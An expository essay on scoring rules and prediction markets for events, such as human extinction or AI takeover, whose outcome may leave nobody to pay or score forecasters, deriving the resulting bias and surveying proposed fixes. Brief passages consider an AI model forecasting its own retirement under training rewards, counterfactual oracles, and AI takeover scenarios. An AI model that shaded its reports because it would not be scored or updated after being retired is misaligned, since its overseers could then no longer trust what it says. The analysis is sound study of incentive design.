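# Scoring rules for events whose resolution the scorer may not survive to observe

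## How forecasters are paid, and what changes if nobody is left to pay

Forecasters who state probabilities are usually rewarded for accuracy, with money, points on a website or a better reputation. For an AI model in training, the reward is a number that determines how the training program adjusts the model. In each case, the reward comes after somebody has checked what happened. For a few questions, such as whether humans will go extinct, one possible outcome would eliminate the person who would check, the person who would collect the reward, or whatever made the reward worth having.

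A prediction market could offer a share that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2100 and nothing otherwise. The share sells for two cents, and a trader puts the chance of extinction at 10%. On an ordinary question she would buy, since a 10% chance of a dollar is worth ten cents. Here she would lose her two cents either way, because the share pays nothing if humanity survives, and if humanity dies out, she and everyone at the exchange will be dead. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, made the same point about an AI apocalypse, saying that buyers lose their stake whether they turn out to be right or wrong.

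She might still buy the share to sell it later, if she expects people to grow more frightened. But then she is relying on a later buyer who has no more use for the payout than she has. Astral Codex Ten's FAQ on prediction markets argues that a fixed end date protects ordinary shares from this sort of speculation. On the day before an election, nobody pays 99 cents for a share they know will be worthless tomorrow, so nobody should pay it two days before, or on any earlier day. By the same reasoning, the price of an extinction share goes to zero, whatever anyone believes about extinction.

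A bet against human extinction pays off in every future where anyone is left to collect. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this is probably a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi, two big real-money exchanges, list no market on human extinction.

### Scores, prices and rewards

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the later outcome into a score or payment. Some formulas that look sensible reward the wrong behaviour. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, which rewards exaggeration. The chance of a six on a fair die is about 17%, but under this rule a forecaster who reports 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who reports 5% scores 0.80.

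A scoring rule is strictly proper if the forecaster's expected score is highest only when she reports the probability she believes. The standard example is the quadratic, or Brier, score. If r is the reported probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is −(r − y)², and the best possible score is zero. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, drop the minus sign and treat the result as a penalty the forecaster tries to minimize. Both conventions are common.

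Suppose the forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. Her options look like this:

| She reports | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, her expected score for reporting r is −0.21 − (r − 0.7)². The penalty for misreporting is the square of the difference between her report and her belief, so she maximizes her expected score by reporting honestly, even if she feels no duty to.

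The last column, though, adds 0.7 times the score if the event happens to 0.3 times the score if it does not, so 70% is her best report only if she expects to receive her score in either case. Changing the formula does not remove this requirement. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper and punishes confident mistakes much more harshly (moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong), but it has the same requirement.

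At resolution, somebody establishes the answer to a question and settles the scores or bets. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can do this.

Prediction markets infer probabilities from prices instead of asking people for them. People trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, and observers read a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance. Astral Codex Ten explains why this is reasonable. If a forecaster with a good record puts an election result at 90% and the share costs 30 cents, anyone can triple their money on average by buying, and the buying drives the price up to about 90 cents. The traders themselves fund the payout. One person pays 75 cents for the share that wins if the event happens, another pays 25 cents for the share that wins if it does not, and whoever is right gets the dollar. All of this assumes that the exchange will still be able to pay, and that a dollar buys as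 much in one outcome as in the other.

AI models can learn to forecast from the same formulas through an outcome reward, a training signal computed from what happened after the model made its forecast. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with the quadratic score as its reward. Others have since also let the model do its own research. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, after which it forecast better than all four frontier models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each event at several dates before it resolved and scored each forecast against the eventual outcome. The model's average quadratic penalty on one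 set of test questions fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

Those projects trained on events that were already over. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains in real time, so each update has to wait for the questions to resolve. At 8 pm the model forecasts a batch of questions due to resolve the next day, and the system stores the forecasts. At 8:30 pm the following day a program looks up the answers, fills in the rewards and updates the model's parameters.

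The model's reward is a number whose only effect is to change the next version of the parameters. The word "reward" is slightly misleading, because the model receives nothing it could keep or spend. If the number never arrives, or arrives when no model is being trained, the forecast has no effect on the parameters.

### Three ways for the payment to fail

Extinction would leave nobody to pay forecasters, but much smaller events can also remove the payer. The commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that a prediction market cannot price the chance that terrorists will destroy its servers, that it will go bankrupt, or that a hostile regulation will stop it from paying out. Bankers call the general problem wrong way risk. The derivatives industry's definition, given in an explainer of that name from the trade publication Risk.net, is essentially that the other party to a contract is weakest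 when it owes the most, as in the extreme case of a bank that sold insurance against its own collapse.

A payer can also survive and decline to pay in full. In early 2026 Kalshi ran a market on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office as Iran's Supreme Leader before 1 March. Reports of his death emerged on 28 February, and traders who had bet that he would leave expected a dollar per share. According to Finance Magnates' *'Khamenei Out' Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*, the exchange invoked a "death carve-out" in the contract and settled at the last price before the news broke. Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* covers the class action that followed. Whoever wins the lawsuit, a trader who had read the contract and thought Khamenei would most likely leave office by dying had good reason to value the share below the probability that he would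 leave.

The payer may also survive when the forecaster does not. A man who bets on his own death cannot enjoy the winnings, but his family may, and life insurance depends on his caring about that. It is less clear what would take the family's place for an AI model. Suppose a developer asks a model in live training whether the developer will retire it within the month, and then does retire it. The developer can still compute the score, but can no longer use it to adjust the model, which has left training. The developer could apply the score to the model's successor, but then someone has to decide whether the successor counts as the same forecaster.

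Finally, the payment may arrive and be worthless. An Australian commenting on *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* described hesitating to bet on nuclear war because the markets settle in US dollars. He thought Australia's government was much more likely than most to keep functioning after such a war, so a payout he could spend there would be worth more to him than to other traders. No exchange offered one. A payout can therefore lose more of its value for some traders than for others. After an AI catastrophe, it may be worthless to everyone. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, offered a bet on such a catastrophe, asked what anybody could pay in that world that would be as good as $50 is today.

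Human extinction causes all three failures at once, so fixing only one achieves little. For example, an exchange could lock the stakes in software that pays the winners without any staff, but no winners would be alive to receive the money.

An AI takeover with survivors is a more mixed case, and possibly the more likely one. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author calls low-effort and very speculative, concludes that large fractions of people would die but that literal extinction seems unlikely. A forecaster might well survive and remember the bet, but the exchange might not exist. What the money could buy would depend on what the AI systems in charge let people own. The main worry is therefore that the payment would be worthless, though the lack of anyone to make it is nearly as serious.

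Unlike extinction, retraining a model changes only the forecaster and leaves the developer, its records and its money intact. A solution that needs a surviving scorer could therefore work for retraining but not for extinction.

### Slow questions and vague questions

Paying forecasters for predictions about extinction can make a false report more profitable than an honest one. Questions that take too long to resolve, or that have no agreed standard for what counts as an answer, are also hard to score, but they need not create this incentive.

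Delayed payment can keep traders out of a market. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a market on the US election of 2100 in which Democratic shares cost 25 cents and a trader thinks they are worth 50. She expects buying them to double her money on average, but leaving it in the stock market at 4% a year would multiply it by about twenty. She therefore stays out, and so does a trader with the opposite opinion, for the same reason. Investing the stakes in an index fund until 2100 would in principle bring both of them back, but it would do nothing for the buyer of an extinction share. Delay is also a nuisance in AI training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the rewards for live forecasts as sparse and late.

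Vague questions, and questions whose answers never turn up, mostly go unscored. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are too unclear, and nobody gains or loses points. Han and colleagues found that on average about 36% of their questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and they dropped these from training. That wastes a lot of forecasts. It does not bias the rest so long as a question is equally likely to go missing whether the true answer is yes or no, because the forecaster's two possible scores then shrink by the same fraction and the honest probability still comes out best. (Some of the missing events had been postponed or cancelled, so the condition may not hold exactly.)

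Forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs when the chance of payment, or its weight, depends on the answer. This happens even on harmless questions, such as the example in Metaculus's scoring guide of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. If the site averaged each forecaster's score over the days up to resolution, the early days would count for more whenever the answer was Yes, and people could gain by reporting nearly 100% at the start and lowering it later. Metaculus therefore averages over the whole scheduled period and scores the days after an early resolution as zero.

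Ye and colleagues found a similar fault in a popular training algorithm, which divides each reward by the spread of rewards in a group of attempts. Because the spread can differ between outcomes, the division can give them unequal weights. Training can then pull the model away from its honest probability even though the scoring rule is strictly proper, so the researchers removed the division.

In both cases somebody was there to correct the weights. Metaculus also warns that questions with no clear way to resolve as No create bad incentives, because the only realistic results are Yes or no score. An extinction question has the opposite defect, since it can only resolve as No or go unscored. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), a Metaculus question, is scheduled to resolve on 2 January 2100. If humans are extinct by then, no administrator will be left to resolve it as Yes.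 Otherwise, an administrator will resolve it as No.

People have proposed several ways to still get honest forecasts. In a prepaid bet, the person who expects catastrophe receives money now and repays more if the world survives. Some economists look for signs of the danger in the prices of ordinary financial assets, since investors who expected the world to end would save and borrow differently today. A proxy question is about something that will resolve while people are alive, chosen because its answer bears on a question that may not. Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters are paid for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, rather than what will happen. Another option is to ask superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, without paying for the extinction question itself, in the hope that their skill carries over. For AI models, one proposal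 is the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system whose operators score it only in randomly chosen rounds in which nobody reads its answer.

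## Why an unpaid outcome biases the best report

Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening by a set date. If it does not happen, she will collect her score as usual. If it does, she thinks the forecasting site has an even chance of surviving to pay her, and she expects the money to be worth a tenth of what it is worth today. A dollar promised to her if the catastrophe happens is therefore worth five cents to her (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05), while a dollar promised if it does not is worth a full dollar.

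We call these two numbers a and b. Each is the chance that she is paid in one of the outcomes, weighted by what the payment would be worth to her there. Here a is 0.05 and b is 1, so the payment ratio, a/b, is 0.05. For an AI model in training, a and b are the chances, in each outcome, that the score is ever used to update the model's parameters. If the forecaster doesn't want to influence the event, her belief and the payment ratio determine her most profitable report.

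### The size of the bias

Write p for her belief, r for her report, S₁(r) for her score if the event happens and S₀(r) for her score if it does not. On an ordinary question she chooses r to maximize

p·S₁(r) + (1 − p)·S₀(r),

and under a strictly proper rule the maximum lies at r = p and nowhere else. When payment is less likely or less valuable in one outcome, she maximizes

pa·S₁(r) + (1 − p)b·S₀(r)

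instead. (If nobody pays her, it makes no difference what she reported, so that case drops out.) The two weights no longer add up to 1. Dividing both by their total, pa + (1 − p)b, corrects this without moving the maximum, because the total does not depend on r. The weights become q and 1 − q, where

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

She now has the same problem as a forecaster with belief q on an ordinary question, so her best report is q. The argument requires only that the scoring rule be strictly proper, so the bias is the same size under every such rule.

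The formula is simpler in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. She reports her true odds multiplied by a/b, which shifts her log odds by ln(a/b). If she believes the chance is 20%, her true odds are 0.25. With a payment ratio a/b of 0.5, she reports odds of 0.125, or 11.1%, and with a ratio of 0.05, she reports odds of 0.0125, or 1.2%.

| Her belief | Best report, a/b = 0.5 | Best report, a/b = 0.05 | Best report, a = 0 |
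|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 31.0% | 0% |

If the forecaster in the example honestly reports 20%, her expected quadratic penalty is 0.038, with each possible penalty weighted by how much it matters to her. Reporting 1.2% lowers it to 0.010.

Only the ratio of a to b affects the best report, so questions that go missing at random weaken the incentive to be honest without biasing it. If a and b are both zero, the forecaster gains nothing from any report, honest or not.

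### Two repairs that stop working at zero

One repair is to pay more in the outcome where payment counts for less. If the site multiplies the score by b/a when the event happens, the weight on that outcome rises from pa to pb. The weight on the other outcome is (1 − p)b, so the honest report is best again. With a = 0.05 and b = 1, the multiplier is 20.

Whoever sets the multiplier has to know a, and any error biases the report. Suppose the forecaster's true belief is 20% and the site multiplies by 20. Her best report is 9% if she puts a at 0.02 and 50% if she puts it at 0.2. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows more generally that a payer must compensate an interested expert according to the expert's utility function, and that a payer who knows this function only within bounds cannot ensure honesty but can bound the misreport. Here the bounds would be 9% and 50%.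 A promise to pay twenty times the usual amount falls due in the catastrophe, when the site can least afford it, so making the promise may itself reduce a.

The other repair leaves the payments alone and converts the report afterwards. Solving the formula for p gives

p = qb / (qb + (1 − q)a),

which turns a report of 1.2% back into a belief of 20%. For small a this conversion is delicate. If the forecaster rounds her report to 1%, the formula returns 17%, and if she rounds to 2% it returns 29%. It also assumes that she really did shade her report. A conscientious forecaster who says 20% because she believes 20% would come out at 83%.

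Both repairs fail when a is zero. No multiplier makes a payment count if nobody will receive it, and the conversion formula becomes zero divided by zero. A forecaster who thinks extinction has a 1% chance and one who thinks it has a 99% chance both do best by reporting zero, so nobody can recover their beliefs from their reports.

The price of a share moves in the same way. Let a share that pays $1 in the event cost m dollars. Buying it leaves the trader 1 − m dollars richer if the event happens and m dollars poorer if it does not. Weighted by what the money is worth to her, the gain is pa(1 − m) and the loss is (1 − p)bm, and the two are equal when m = q. A trader who believes 20%, with a payment ratio of 0.05, will therefore buy below 1.2 cents and sell above it. If everyone in the market shares her belief and her ratio, the price settles at 1.2 cents, and an observer who reads prices as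 probabilities concludes that traders see a 1.2% risk. (This treats her stake as money that the catastrophe would have made nearly worthless anyway. If she could enjoy it today, she would pay at most pa, or one cent.)

### Why small payments are not enough

Statisticians studied a milder form of the problem decades ago. They began with a different fault in scoring rules, which is that people who dislike risk may not report what they believe. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an analyst thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. Under a quadratic rule, reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50%.

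Bruno de Finetti, who based much of the theory of subjective probability on betting, thought this fault harmless if the sums were small, because few people are risk-averse about pennies. He called this assumption the hypothesis of rigidity. Kadane and Winkler (1987) showed in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* that small payments do not solve the whole problem, because the forecaster may have other money that depends on the event.

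Suppose a homeowner will have $200,000 if the river stays within its banks and $50,000 if it floods her house. If, as economists often assume, the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to her wealth, a dollar in a flood is worth four times as much as one without a flood. The payment ratio is then 4, and a belief of 20% produces a report of 50%. Cutting the payment from $100 to one cent doesn't change the report, because it reduces the payment's value by the same factor in both outcomes. Kadane and Winkler therefore added the no-stakes condition, which requires the expert's fortune, apart from payments for the forecast, to be independent of the event.

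Kadane and Winkler published a fuller treatment in 1988, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. It compares lotteries, promissory notes and scoring rules as ways of eliciting a probability from an expert. In the lottery procedure, the expert compares a prize that depends on the event with the same prize at a known chance. Her stated probability is the known chance at which she is indifferent between the two. A promissory note pays a fixed sum if the event happens, so the price she puts on it implies a probability.

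If an extra dollar is always worth the same to the expert, all three procedures recover her true belief. If its value varies, the lottery still works as long as she has no stake in the event, while scoring rules and promissory notes also need the payments to shrink towards zero. If its value varies and she has a stake, all three can fail to recover her true belief.

Everyone has a stake in human extinction, so no forecaster meets the no-stakes condition for it. Kadane and Winkler can drop that condition only when a dollar is always worth the same to the forecaster. That exception doesn't apply here either, because money would be worth nothing to a forecaster who had died.

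Kadane and colleagues report particularly extreme results for an expert in a market at equilibrium. A short calculation shows how these can arise. Suppose shares in an event cost 10 cents and a trader believes the chance is 20%. Each share she buys makes her richer if the event happens and poorer if it does not, so the value to her of an extra dollar if it happens falls relative to that of an extra dollar if it does not. She stops buying when the ratio of these values reaches 4/9, because the next share is then worth exactly 10 cents to her. If somebody now offers her a small quadratic score for her forecast, her best report is 10%. A trader who believed 50% would have kept buying until the ratio reached 1/9, and her best report would also be 10%, so a researcher who paid both for their forecasts would learn only the market price.

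### Why choices alone do not reveal beliefs

The homeowner's stakes are financial, so an investigator could in principle look up her insurance policy and correct for them. More generally, utility is state-dependent when the same payment is worth more in some outcomes than in others, for whatever reason. Grief, illness and the end of civilization all have this effect, but an investigator couldn't find it in financial records.

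Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argued in 1990 that choices alone cannot fix a person's probabilities when the value of money may depend on the outcome. Choices depend only on the product of each outcome's probability and the value of money in that outcome. A forecaster who believes an event is 20% likely and values money half as much if it happens accepts and refuses the same bets as one who believes it is 11.1% likely and values money equally either way. Raising anyone's odds for an event and lowering the relative value of money there by the same factor predicts the same bets, so observing more bets cannot separate belief from value.

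*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives an example of how far apart the readings can be. A man is paralysed by a neurological disease and may or may not recover within the year. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. The usual reading of her indifference is that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But she loves her husband and would value money far more if he were well. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, the same indifference means she gives him a 10% chance. Tsakas also derives the odds formula above for the quadratic score, and notes that applied work using the score assumes the ratio is 1.

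The problem is old. Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern decision theory, conceded in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that it was serious, and added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) works through several versions of a case Aumann and Savage discussed, in which Mr. Smith bets on whether his wife will survive an operation. In one version he is downhearted, and if she dies he will enjoy everything half as much. He thinks her chances are even, but he bets as if the probability of her death were one in three. In another version he is devastated, and if she dies no sum of money will mean anything to him. He still thinks her chances are even, but he bets as if she were certain to live.

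The devastated husband is the case where a = 0, which matters most for extinction. Baccelli notes that a person might ignore payments in some outcome either because she thinks it impossible or because she thinks it possible but doesn't care what she is paid if it happens. Her bets look the same in either case. Baccelli's other example is an expert on a foreign election who believes a certain candidate will win and thinks this so disastrous that no payoff would console her. A stranger who relied on her bets would conclude that the candidate had no chance.

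One way around this is to ask about imaginary situations instead of real bets. Mr. Smith might compare having $50 after a successful operation with having $50 after a failed one, at chances the questioner specifies. His answers show how much money matters to him in each outcome, and dividing that out of his real bets leaves his beliefs. Baccelli finds that this works for the downhearted husband. For the devastated one, it shows that he ignores money because he would not care about it, not because he rules out his wife's death, but his wife still does not learn what he thinks her chances are. Also, nobody can pay either husband for honest answers about choices he will never face.

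### Lottery tickets and insurance

Some economists have tried paying forecasters in chances at a fixed prize instead of cash, so that a score of 0.94 gives the forecaster a 94% chance of winning. If she maximizes expected utility, she values a 94% chance of the prize exactly 94% as much as getting it for certain, however risk-averse she is about money, so she no longer has an incentive to hedge towards 50%. Harrison, of Georgia State University, and co-authors tested this with experimental subjects under the quadratic score and found evidence that it removes the effect of risk attitudes.

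Paying forecasters in lottery tickets does not remove the effect of stakes. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that this method still requires the prize to be worth the same in every outcome. A prize for forecasting extinction does not meet that condition, because the forecasters could not enjoy it if extinction occurred.

Robin Hanson's lottery insurance game is a more ambitious attempt. It first replaces the forecaster's private probability with the probability that someone with a known starting probability would reach after seeing the same evidence. This is enough because a client usually wants an expert's information. If the starting probability of a disaster is 5% and the expert's evidence is four times as likely when a disaster is coming as when one isn't, the resulting probability is about 17%, whatever the expert initially believed.

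Hanson's scheme gets that answer by having the forecasters play an insurance game with lottery tickets before any of them has learned anything relevant. Rational players who reach an equilibrium then behave as though a ticket were worth the same in every outcome and as though they all shared the known starting probability. A proper score paid in tickets then elicits the 17%. The trader who always reported the market price did not reveal her opinion, but a similar effect is useful here because the game cancels out the players' old beliefs and their stakes, so that only new information can change their reports.

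This is elegant and covers many kinds of stakes, but not an outcome in which tickets are worthless. After the game, a player has to act as though she prefers more tickets to fewer if the event happens. Somebody who expects to be dead in that case will trade those tickets away for nothing, and no insurance contract can give her a reason to want them back. Timing is also a problem for extinction, because the players would have to enter the game before they knew anything relevant, and people have been reading and arguing about the risks for years.

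### Asking a different question in each outcome

Tsakas's own solution goes further than the others. He asks the wife about a related uncertainty, which he calls a proxy, and never about how likely her husband is to recover. The proxy need not resolve any earlier than the original question.

Suppose the husband has entered a drug trial in which half the patients get the drug and half get a placebo, and the wife does not know which he received. Tsakas asks her for two probabilities. If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug? And if he stays paralysed, how likely is it then? She answers 80% and 40%. Since the overall chance of the drug is 50%, only one probability of recovery fits both answers:

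0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5, so x = 0.25.

That 25% includes the possibility that the drug helped. Recovery with the drug accounts for 20 points and recovery with the placebo for 5. The placebo has a 50% chance overall, so her probability of recovery without the drug is 5/50, or 10%, which is the belief Tsakas wanted to measure.

She has no reason to distort either answer. Tsakas scores her answer about recovery only if her husband recovers, and her answer about paralysis only if he does not. Money may be worth 81 times as much to her in one case as in the other, but within each case it is worth the same whether he had the drug or the placebo. The factor of 81 therefore multiplies the whole of one score, which doesn't change her best answer. Nobody needs to know the payment ratio in advance, because once the wife's belief is known, her insurance choice reveals what money is worth to her in each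 case.

For a catastrophe with survivors, this is an improvement on multiplying by 20. The method needs a second uncertainty whose probability everybody accepts, which is related to the catastrophe, and which the forecaster would not care about once she knew whether the catastrophe had happened. Tsakas shows how to create one. The investigator collects predictions from a group of experts and puts a ball in one of two colours in an urn for each prediction. He then adds meaningless balls in both colours and draws one ball from the urn. The forecaster learns its colour and how many balls of that colour represent genuine predictions. She then says how likely the drawn ball is to represent one, first supposing that the catastrophe happens and then supposing that it does not. Even at a = 0.05 her best answers are honest, though the incentive behind one of them is weak.

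At a = 0, the forecaster has no incentive to give that answer. Tsakas's theorem assumes that she cares about payments in every outcome. When he relaxes this assumption, he follows Savage in treating the outcomes where she doesn't care as having zero probability, so the calculation would leave out an extinction that she thinks quite likely.

The wife's answers can set a lower limit on the chance of paralysis. Suppose she is unsure whether her husband has a gene that half of all men carry, and she would care about money only if he recovered. She can still honestly report the chance that he has the gene if he recovers, which she puts at 80%. His chance of recovery then cannot be above 62.5%, because otherwise more than half of men like him would have the gene. So she must put the chance of paralysis at 37.5% or more, but her answer can't show whether she puts it at 38% or 99%. A similar limit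 for extinction would require a fact that greatly affects humanity's survival and whose probability is undisputed, and it is hard to think of one.

### When the data stop before the answer arrives

Medical statisticians routinely score forecasts whose outcomes they never see. When a patient moves away or the study ends, they know only that the patient had not relapsed by the last visit. They call such a record censored and have good methods for dealing with it, which raises the question of whether extinction could be treated as another case of censoring.

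Suppose a doctor forecasts whether a patient will relapse within a year. A patient who relapses in month three counts if the study was still following her then, but one who stays well counts only if the study followed her for the whole year. If 90% of patients are still in the study at three months and 60% at a year, then for a relapse in month three a is 0.9 and b is 0.6. Relapses are overrepresented among the complete records, so a doctor who is scored only on those records and believes the chance of relapse is 20% would do best to report 27%.

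The standard remedy is to weight each record by the inverse of its chance of being observed. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) derive this as one case of a general method that cuts off the forecast at the same point as the data and scores what remains. In their version of the quadratic score, the penalty for an observed relapse is multiplied by the chance of being followed for the whole year divided by the chance of being followed up to the relapse. In the example this factor is 0.6/0.9, the b/a of the first repair.

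Scores built this way are provably proper under two conditions. The scorer must use the correct probabilities of dropping out, and dropping out must be conditionally independent of the event. This means that, given everything on record about a patient, the time she leaves the study carries no further information about when she will relapse. Even then, a score can be strictly proper only over the period that follow-up can cover. If a study lasts two years, two forecasts that agree about those years but differ about the fifth will always get the same score.

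The source of the weights also matters. In simulations, Jonkers and colleagues compared the true forecast with four wrong ones under four patterns of dropout. Their scores ranked the true forecast first every time. Some older scores, which recalculate the weights from each forecast they evaluate, ranked it second, and in one pattern several of them ranked it last. A site that let forecasters on a catastrophe question supply their own payment ratios would take a similar risk.

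A fixed cut-off does not by itself make a scoring rule improper. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) covers the scoring of flood forecasts that look exactly seven days ahead. What the river does after day seven isn't scored, but the scoring remains proper because the calendar sets the limit and a flood on day three is still recorded. Suppose instead that any flood large enough to count washes away the river gauge and everything it has recorded. The surviving gauges would then show no major floods, and a forecaster scored against them would do best to predict none.

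In a medical study, the conditional independence assumption is that a patient's departure is independent of her relapse, given her records. Extinction violates this assumption because it ends the observation. If humanity dies out in 2060, observation stops in 2060 too, and no amount of background information makes the two dates independent. The chance of recording an extinction when it happens is zero, so the weight that would correct for the missing record is one divided by zero, which is undefined. The score then includes only the penalty for predicting an extinction that did not come, and a forecaster minimizes that penalty by reporting a probability of zero.

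Smaller catastrophes violate the assumption less severely. An AI takeover that closed most exchanges but left a few running would still produce some records, though fewer than a peaceful year would. Jonkers and colleagues, who also forecast kidney injury in intensive care, face the same difficulty there because observation ends when a patient is discharged or dies. They warn that the severity of an illness may affect both the injury and the end of observation in ways that aren't recorded, and that the size of the resulting distortion generally can't be determined from the observed data alone. Anyone correcting forecasts of a takeover would have the same trouble, because they would need to estimate how likely the forecasters were to collect their winnings afterwards, and they could not do so from years in which no takeover occurred.

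## What extinction questions show on forecasting platforms

Metaculus accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. On a question about human extinction, a forecaster who cared only about points would enter 0.1%. Yet in November 2025 the community forecast on the site's main extinction question, by jzima, was 1%, from about 1,700 people.

The number is much higher on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade with play money called mana. In June 2026, Dillard's page *Manifold Creator* listed his market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 at 14%, with 814 traders. His question covers only AI, while jzima's covers every cause, so Manifold's number would be lower if both crowds agreed about the risks. The survival effect, the pull towards zero when nobody is left to pay, applies on both sites, so it can't by itself explain why Manifold's number is fourteen times the other.

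### Should readers discount the numbers?

Some people think Metaculus's extinction forecasts are too low. In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, the user Linch quoted a Metaculus forecaster who had worked out that the best strategy was to enter the lowest possible probability. The forecaster described this as "a pseudo humorous comment". Linch suspected that some people took such comments seriously, and advised readers to rely more on other sources.

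The opposite view is that people who forecast for points or reputation mostly say what they think, so it is enough to ask them to be honest. This is the policy of Metaculus, which tells tournament forecasters that "you should predict your true belief on any question" and whose staff have given the same advice for questions where extinction biases the incentives. Money is not the main motive on the site. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes interest and a desire to help as the primary ones.

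A reply to Linch gave a better argument for this view, saying that gaming a question about 2100 is hardly worth anyone's time. A forecaster can enjoy the points only if they are alive in 2100, Metaculus still exists, and they still care. Another commenter put these chances at 1%, 6% and 15%, which multiply to about one in 10,000. On Metaculus's baseline scale, a forecast of 50% earns nothing and certainty in the right answer earns 100. A forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 10% but enters 0.1% gains about 15 points if humanity survives. Multiplied by one in 10,000, that is 0.0015 points. The payment ratio is still zero, so forecasters still have an incentive to understate the risk, but even a slight preference for telling the truth outweighs it.

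The person who made this argument conceded that it is weaker for nearer dates. Most people forecasting the chance of extinction by 2030 expect to see their scores if humanity survives, so they could score better by bidding low than by forecasting honestly. The same person was unsure whether to discuss the problem publicly, since talk of other people bidding low might weaken the social norm against it.

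Metaculus has been able to change other rules that rewarded dishonesty. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, pointed out that its tournaments gave prizes only to the top few forecasters, which encouraged people to distort their probabilities for a better chance of winning. In March 2024 Metaculus introduced a formula that it considers effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters. No formula can reward honesty on extinction questions, so Metaculus can only ask forecasters to answer them honestly.

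Asking may be enough to stop deliberate shading, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to work hard on the question. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, another forum post, lists further complaints from Linch: forecasters have no incentive to do well on these questions, get almost no feedback, and are badly calibrated about such risks. Linch also thought that one of their own comments had changed the community's estimates by about 10%. These problems could all occur even if every forecaster were honest.

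### Forecasts that do not fit together

The community forecast is a median, which hides a lot of disagreement. will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus forecasters, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In October 2024 the question's page showed 70 forecasters with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. If half of them were at or below 1%, the other half must have averaged about 25%. Nobody playing for points would have entered numbers that high, so many of these forecasters evidently had other aims.

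A minority of forecasters who understate their probabilities could still move the median. Suppose a fifth of forecasters enter 0.1% whatever they believe. The published median then falls at the 37.5th percentile of the honest forecasts instead of the 50th. The difference could be large when opinions are as spread out as they were here, and nobody knows how many forecasters understate their probabilities.

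The forecasts also change considerably over time. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post from about early 2025, reports 7% for will_aldred's question. By October 2025 the forecast was 2%, with 142 forecasters. The forecast on jzima's question rose from 0.3% in July 2025 to 1% that October.

Some of the contradictions between questions are weaker than they look. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* contrasts the 0.3% with the Ragnarök series, a set of Metaculus questions about global catastrophes. The community's answers imply a 12.16% chance that the population falls by more than 95% by 2100. But a 95% fall would leave about 400 million people, and on a related question 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling below that number. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 2.7%.

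Metaculus also calculates a forecast that gives more weight to people with good records. On the Ragnarök questions, this forecast implies 3.66% instead of 12.16%. Multiplying 3.66% by 22% gives 0.8%, close to the 1% on jzima's question. This agreement is not very reassuring, because nobody could resolve the 22% question as Yes either. People with good records may give lower numbers because they know more or because they care more about points.

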